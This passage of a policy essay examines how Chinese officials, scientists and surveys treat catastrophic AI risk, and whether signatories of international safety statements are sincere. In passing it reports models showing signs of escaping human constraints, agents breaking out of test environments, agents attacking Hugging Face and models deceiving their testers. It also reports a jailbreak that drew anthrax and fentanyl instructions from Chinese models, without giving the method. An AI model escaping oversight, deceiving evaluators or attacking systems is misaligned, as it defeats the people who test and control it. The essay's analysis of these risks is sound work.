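3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users leak them.
4. Certain countries use "national security" as an excuse to monopolise the technology.
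5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions strain the way society is governed, and the law falls behind.
6. AI transforms warfare.

None of the six is about people losing control of an AI system. Social stability appears twice, first as a matter of political security and then, in fifth place, as a problem of bias, privacy and responsibility. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) explains the first worry. AI can now produce persuasive, apparently human opinions so cheaply that an opponent could manufacture them on an industrial scale, and the ministry sees this as a danger to the Party's hold on power.

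Most of Chen's risks involve an enemy, as one would expect from a minister whose job is to counter them. In April he had published a long essay in *Qiushi* on threats to China. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, quotes him on the "tremendous impact of AI on future warfare and human civilization", which he raised when writing about the war in Iran. He can see AI as a danger on a huge scale, but the danger he describes comes from armies that use it.

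Two lists from the security side of the Chinese state, less than two weeks apart, differ on the signatories' main concern. It would be wrong to treat either as the view of "Beijing". Chen has more political weight than Wang, but Wang's office is part of the body that regulates AI companies.

### One sentence in Qiushi

*Qiushi* published its essay on the global governance of AI on 16 November 2026, under the name Qing Yuan. The important passage is two-thirds of the way through a paragraph on cross-border risks.

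The writer first describes fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The writer then calls it "more alarming" that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发, the term for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of progress. That reading makes the process sound less like machines rapidly improving themselves, but the threat to human survival remains in either reading.

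The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. The writer wants better tools for detecting risks, room for industry to experiment, and red lines, which the writer does not define. Because rival blocs distrust each other, the writer says countries should first cooperate on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is sensible diplomacy, but it delays work on the danger that the writer finds most alarming.

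Readers disagree about whether the essay signals a change of policy. Matt Sheehan calls its language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, while others may take it as the journal's own view. The journal's editors clearly stood by the passage, since on 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version that repeated it word for word and left out the complaints about export controls.

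For now, the evidence is stronger that policy has not changed. The essay quotes Xi's four proposals from his July speech on AI, and none of them mentions human survival. In that speech, according to Xinhua, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, which is not a call to slow down. The essay also gives no ministry a new task. It shows that a writer may now discuss human extinction in the Party's theory journal, but a law or binding standard on the same danger would be much stronger evidence of a policy change.

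The essay names no signatory and cites none of their statements. It resembles the paper that Zeng and his colleagues presented in Wuzhen a year earlier, which also combined a warning about human survival with complaints about export controls and exclusive "small cliques". The resemblance makes it plausible that the writer knew their work but doesn't prove it, because the complaints were already common in official writing and the year's incidents had made the danger easier to see.

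### Concordia AI

Concordia AI helps the scientists, foreign researchers and Chinese institutions exchange ideas. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, a Bengio-led survey of the evidence, and Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on it. Concordia also wrote its risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose membership of CnAISDA may give Concordia's ideas a route to officials.

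Concordia's reports on the state of AI safety in China, which began in 2023 and had a new edition in 2026, bring together scattered research, company promises and government texts. Foreign readers who don't know Chinese rely heavily on them. Concordia's head signed the CAIS statement, so the organisation is part of the movement it describes and has some reason to emphasise progress. It has also reported disappointments, including how little officials said about AI safety at Wuzhen. Its reports are good evidence that a document exists and of what it contains, but they can't show on their own why officials wrote it.

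### The dialogue with Washington

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence, the highest-level step so far. Superintelligence was missing from both Wang's and Chen's lists that month. The London signatories had said in April that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, but neither government is known to have credited them.

Fu's security studies centre at Tsinghua is a more plausible route for expert influence. It has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security, and such talks let each side try out ideas before diplomats commit to them. Any link between these talks and the September agreement remains an inference.

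After the two leaders met again in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Zeng had asked the Security Council for something similar in 2023. But Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, so the idea was official policy well before Bessent spoke.

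Thorbecke wants companies and researchers to have direct channels for sharing safety information, because they would usually learn of a rogue agent before any minister did. CnAISDA could be the Chinese contact for such a channel, but it would need staff available to respond.

### What official outlets print

Official outlets now print warnings about terrorists with weapons knowledge, AI-driven cyberattacks and agents that escape their tests. They also print warnings of extinction, though often as foreign news. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a September *Global Times* report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. An editor can publish such a claim without endorsing it. The *Qiushi* writer went further by giving the warning as a Chinese author.

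Other concerns seem to be missing. Neither Wang nor the *Qiushi* writer mentions Yao's central worry, that models may deceive their testers, although a state research institute now tests for such deception. None of the official texts described here calls for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Chen names American models as a danger, but no official discussed here names a Chinese laboratory as a possible source of catastrophe. These officials also don't discuss the possibility that an AI system could obey a government perfectly and still do enormous harm.

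## Whether the signatories speak for Chinese experts, and whether they mean it

Officials who hear warnings from Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi may wonder whether other Chinese experts agree and whether the two men mean what they say. Surveys provide some evidence on the first question. Sincerity is harder to judge, because surveys can't measure it and a signature is weak evidence of it.

### What the surveys found

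Three surveys asked about human extinction or something close to it. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the answers of 1,032 people in China, surveyed in the summer of 2021. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers around the world and compared them by where they took their first degree. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities.

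| Who answered | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People in China, 2021 | Does strong AI pose existential risks to humans? | 68% said yes |
| AI researchers with first degrees from Asia, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment? | The median answer was 10% |
| Tsinghua and Peking University students, 2024 | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten the human race? | 17% agreed that it could, 64% disagreed |

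The 68 and 17 per cent figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that Chinese opinion became calmer. Zeng and Sun defined strong AI as a system that matches or surpasses people in every respect. The students' question was about "machines with AI", and only half of them thought AI would ever be more intelligent than people. The 2021 question also left out probability, so someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could have answered yes. The students' result is hard to interpret too, because they were asked how worried they were, but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that AI could be an extinction-level threat.

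The samples were also very different. Zeng and Sun distributed their questionnaire partly through the messaging app WeChat. About 29 per cent of respondents worked in AI research or development, and they were less likely than the rest to see an existential risk. But 72 per cent of the 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations did see one. This is the best evidence here that senior Chinese scientists share the signatories' concern. However, the group is small, and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), who had long been interested in the subject, helped the researchers reach the organisations that invited these respondents.

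In the same survey, 77 per cent said that people should develop strong AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent must have thought that strong AI endangers human existence and that people should build it anyway. Gao Wen's view that the danger is real but development should not slow down was evidently common long before American companies asked for a slowdown.

Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in Asia were more worried than those who had studied in North America or Europe, where the median was 5 per cent. But Asia includes India and Japan, and a researcher with a first degree from Beijing may have worked in California ever since. The difference disappeared when a separate question asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, with the median chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent for Asia too. Only 15 per cent of the researchers who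 received an invitation took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk view for granted.

Support for a pause was limited. In April 2023, days after the pause letter appeared, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and a sister organisation, both of which Zeng leads, surveyed 566 people across China. About 33 per cent wanted a six-month pause of some kind, 31 per cent opposed one and 30 per cent thought it would not work. A year later 35 per cent of the students supported a pause and 43 per cent opposed it. Corvino and Li compare this with an American poll in which about 60 per cent supported a pause.

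Rules were much more popular. In the 2023 survey, 91 per cent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, as did 81 per cent of those who worked on large models. Among the students, 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. So the signatories are probably closer to Chinese opinion when they ask for registration and audits than when they ask for a prohibition.

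Zeng's team also summarised why people opposed the pause or expected it to fail. Some thought the benefits of large models outweighed the harms, or that nobody would stop. Others said the letter was "just a show" or that its supporters overrated the technology. The summary doesn't include the idea that America wanted to hold China back. Perhaps it spread later, or perhaps the team left it out. The only comment in the summary about competition between nations came from the side that wanted a pause.

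The students' political answers call for some caution. Besides supporting regulation, 61 per cent rejected the claim that AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both answers match government policy, and students had to provide a WeChat ID to be paid. But fear of the state is a poor explanation for their most common worry, surveillance or loss of privacy, which about 27 per cent ranked first among the risks of AI. Existential risk was ranked first by the second-largest group, even though the same students put misaligned AI last in a list of likely causes of human extinction. American adults had also put AI last in a similar list.

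*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany and China, is less useful because its results suggest that very few people rated each statement. Its Chinese participants thought it fairly risky for AI to surpass human intelligence, but every one of them gave the maximum score to misuse by criminals. If that result is right, the London statement of April 2026, which was about criminals and terrorists, was closer to ordinary Chinese fears than the earlier statements about machines escaping control.

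All of this evidence is from before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A survey now might well find more concern.

### Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo

Some senior Chinese scientists have worried about advanced AI for years without becoming well known for it abroad. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could surpass the human one. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but said it remained to be seen "whether we’ll encounter angels or devils". He signed the pause letter in 2023.

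Huang's later remarks show how little can be inferred from a signature. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. The essayist calls this implausible, since OpenAI had launched several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview Huang said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp, which is an argument against slowing AI down. He gave no sign of regretting his signature. He has also called for as much investment in responding to the risks as in development, but BAAI, which he chairs, has produced little safety research.

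Zhang Bo's position is harder to classify. He blames the type of AI that companies now build, which learns from data, for the risks, and wants a "third generation" that combines such learning with the explicit knowledge of older systems. Before ChatGPT appeared, he already called the flaws of current systems an immediate worry, but he mostly meant bias and deepfake fraud. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, which later became one of the main dangers in the IDAIS statements.

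He is much closer to Yao on loss of control. He has said that if machines become more intelligent than people, "we will lose control over them", and that such machines should be restricted. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops what he calls subjective consciousness, by which he may mean long-term goals of its own. Foreign readers who know only the lists of signatories could easily miss him, because he has made his case mostly in speeches and interviews at home.

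### Experts who find the danger remote

The signatories have not persuaded most other Chinese experts to worry. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes the Chinese scholars who voice concern about existential risk as an "influential minority". In an interview for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China described bringing up an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, where people didn't think it was possible or thought it was years away. The professor added that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money".

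Researchers from Germany and Britain told the same interviewers that they had similar doubts, and one contrasted them with "Silicon Valley’s completely different mindset". In a caption to its report on Chinese scepticism, The Straits Times wrote that extinction warnings feel "remote and distinctly Western". The interviews suggest that these warnings may be more Californian than Western. If so, many Europeans share the Chinese sceptics' doubts, which then need no special cultural explanation.

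Scepticism has also narrowed. In November 2026, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect AI to match people but do not take superintelligence as seriously. Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". An engineer who expects human-level AI but doubts superintelligence may expect enormous economic change and still find extinction far-fetched. If AI does begin to improve itself quickly, it will be hard to hold both views.

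In an analysis for SCSP, an American policy organisation, Channing Lee explains why the worried experts have limited influence even if their numbers grow. Lee describes the American debate as one between safety and speed, and the Chinese one as mainly between control and speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want the Party to keep control of information and social order. The planning agency and the industry ministry want companies and households to adopt AI quickly, and the government's target is for more than 70 per cent to use new AI devices and agents by 2027. A smaller community is concerned with the most advanced systems and appears to have far less institutional authority than either side.

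Lee's account fits most of the evidence, though it may underrate how well worry about machines can spread among people whose main worry is control. Wang Lihong, the regulator's official, spoke from the control side of the debate when warning of agents breaking out of their test environments. The signatories may have more influence by persuading officials who already want control than by building a powerful group of their own.

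### What a list of signatures leaves out

The IDAIS lists give only the people who signed, and the organisers have not published who they invited or who declined. The fifteen Chinese names from Shanghai would be much stronger evidence of wide support if the organisers had asked sixteen people than if they had asked a hundred. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the people who attended at Ditchley without signing objected to the text, needed an employer's permission or preferred not to sign public statements.

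The organisers have good reason to invite people who are likely to agree, because they want a joint statement at the end of a few days. Choosing guests this way helps diplomacy but makes the dialogues unsuitable for measuring expert opinion. Anyone could sign the pause letter, so a missing name there is better evidence that the person chose not to sign.

Silence is particularly hard to interpret in China. Someone who never signs may think the danger is imaginary, may believe in it but object to one of the remedies, or may think a foreign statement is the wrong place to voice concern. The essayist notes that experts can comment quite freely until the leadership settles on a view, but that prudent people avoid contradicting official policy after that. Silence about a slowdown has therefore been weaker evidence of what experts think since the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal.

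A signature also doesn't show how strongly a person holds a belief. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 50 can sign the same sentence about the risk, but they would probably disagree about almost every policy that has drawbacks.

### Reasons to doubt the signatories

A sceptic can explain all the signatures without supposing that anyone is afraid of AI. A Chinese scientist who signs spends a few days with Turing Award winners and earns a reputation abroad as a responsible person to talk to. The Chinese government gets a place in discussions about global rules while appearing cautious. Western organisers get the Chinese signatories they need to call their statement international, so they have little reason to ask whether those signatories mean it. Nobody has to give anything up in return, because none of the statements is binding.

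The essayist, who is sympathetic to the scientists, thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to join "an ostensible global class of farsighted technical visionaries". The essayist thinks this is most likely when their interest is recent and they have little of substance to say.

The "safety" requirements for companies inside China strengthen the sceptic's case. The country's generative AI standards put political content first. Alex Colville reports for the China Media Project that ten of the seventeen companies behind the domestic safety commitments helped write the standards, as did two scientists who had co-authored a paper on international AI safety with Western researchers. Colville also asked a model from Zhipu, a company that regularly sends people to international safety meetings, about Taiwan's democratisation, and it replied that there was no such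 thing. The same companies and experts can evidently discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners and also help the Party censor chatbots at home.

Practice often falls short of the statements too. In late 2025 Colville reported in another article for the China Media Project that he had got models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to explain how to make anthrax and fentanyl. He used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier but OpenAI had since blocked. Asia Society found in 2026 that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, which are mainly about content. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it.

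Colville's best argument holds even if everyone is honest. He accepts that some Chinese scientists seem sincere, but doubts that the government shares their priorities or that they can push back against it. An official commentary on the 2025 safety framework says it will help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare Chinese AI to expand abroad. Sincere scientists may be more useful for that purpose than cynical ones, because they will be more convincing to foreigners.

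This argument is persuasive about the state but much weaker about the scientists, because Colville's tests cover companies that the scientists do not run. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models failed the tests, was on the IDAIS lists up to the Shanghai dialogue. Zhipu fits this objection less well, because its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines.

### Reasons to believe them

Most of the remarks by Huang, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen that the essayist collected are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad. Such speeches mainly affect what Chinese people think about AI. This is good evidence that the warnings aren't meant to deceive the West, but they could still be insincere, since a scientist may want to look far-sighted to Chinese audiences too.

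The dates are stronger evidence that the signatories mean it. In 2015 Huang was writing about machines that surpass people, and in 2021 Zeng was asking Chinese respondents about existential risk. Neither could have expected an invitation to a dialogue that did not start until October 2023. The remarks that MIRI collected show that Zeng has since kept making the same argument, which he would not have needed to do if he only wanted a place in the dialogue.

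Chinese technical research on deception and self-replication, to which the Shanghai AI Laboratory gives staff and computers, also takes more resources than signing a statement. China's standards for generative AI cover more than politics. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* quotes a 2024 version that tells companies to be careful with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". In a 2024 interview published by the China Media Project itself, an expert said that the Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision that summer referred to public safety rather than control of content.

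The personal risk the signatories took is weaker evidence of their sincerity than it first seems. The foreign ministry aimed its remark about "fearmongering" at Amodei, and made it five months after the London statement, the last of the nine texts. Before then the state press had treated the signatories well. The *Global Times* printed Zeng's speech about extinction, and Huanqiu covered the Shanghai statement without criticizing it. None of the signatories is known to have suffered for signing. Signing a similar statement now would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

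### The same suspicion from the other side

American doubts about the Chinese scientists closely resemble Chinese doubts about Amodei. Thomas Mahnken, who works at an American defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risks in China. He worried that Americans would therefore hamper themselves and move too slowly. People on either side who are suspicious enough can take almost any warning from the other as confirmation.

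Several people told Asia Society that American limits on computing power undermine safety, because they leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing. Chinese laboratories have an obvious interest in making this argument, as Amodei does in arguing for a larger American lead, but either argument may still be right.

Behaviour is better evidence of what people believe when their interests would have led them to do something else. Chan (2026) applies this test to Chinese climate policy in *How China became climate-pilled*. China imports a great deal of oil and gas, so it would want solar panels and electric cars even if its leaders thought climate change was a hoax. But it has plenty of coal, so worry about foreign energy supplies can't explain why it is trying so hard to burn less of it. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers do believe in climate change. The test rules out one self-interested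 motive but not all of them, since burning less coal also cleans the air in Chinese cities.

Several kinds of behaviour could show whether people who warn about AI risk mean it. If they do, they should accept measures that put their own side at a disadvantage. The London signatories' request for delays to open-weight models would burden Chinese developers, but only once one of them delays a release. Amodei has let outside evaluators into Anthropic and put off a training run by six weeks. Unlike keeping chips from China, those steps burden his own company.

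Signatories who mean what they signed should also say the same thing in Chinese and in English. Their record is mixed but doesn't look like a plan to deceive. The Chinese version of the Ditchley statement is more alarming than the English one, whereas CnAISDA's Chinese text leaves out the warning thresholds that its English text includes. Amodei can hardly have been hiding his plans for China, since his critics quoted them from an essay he had published.

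DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for the most serious risks without publishing the results, according to SCSP. This is another sign that the concern is sincere, since a company that only wanted to impress foreigners would publish them. But secrecy makes the tests less useful to everyone else, and outsiders can't tell whether a bad result has ever stopped a release.

Persistence may be the easiest sign of sincerity to watch for. Amodei kept calling for a slower pace after Trump had dismissed the idea. In Hong Kong in December 2026, less than three months after the "fearmongering" remark, Xue Lan said that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed its limits. His statement was mild, but he made it while others in the room were rejecting a slowdown. A signatory would need much more courage to publicly ask a named Chinese laboratory to hold back its next model.
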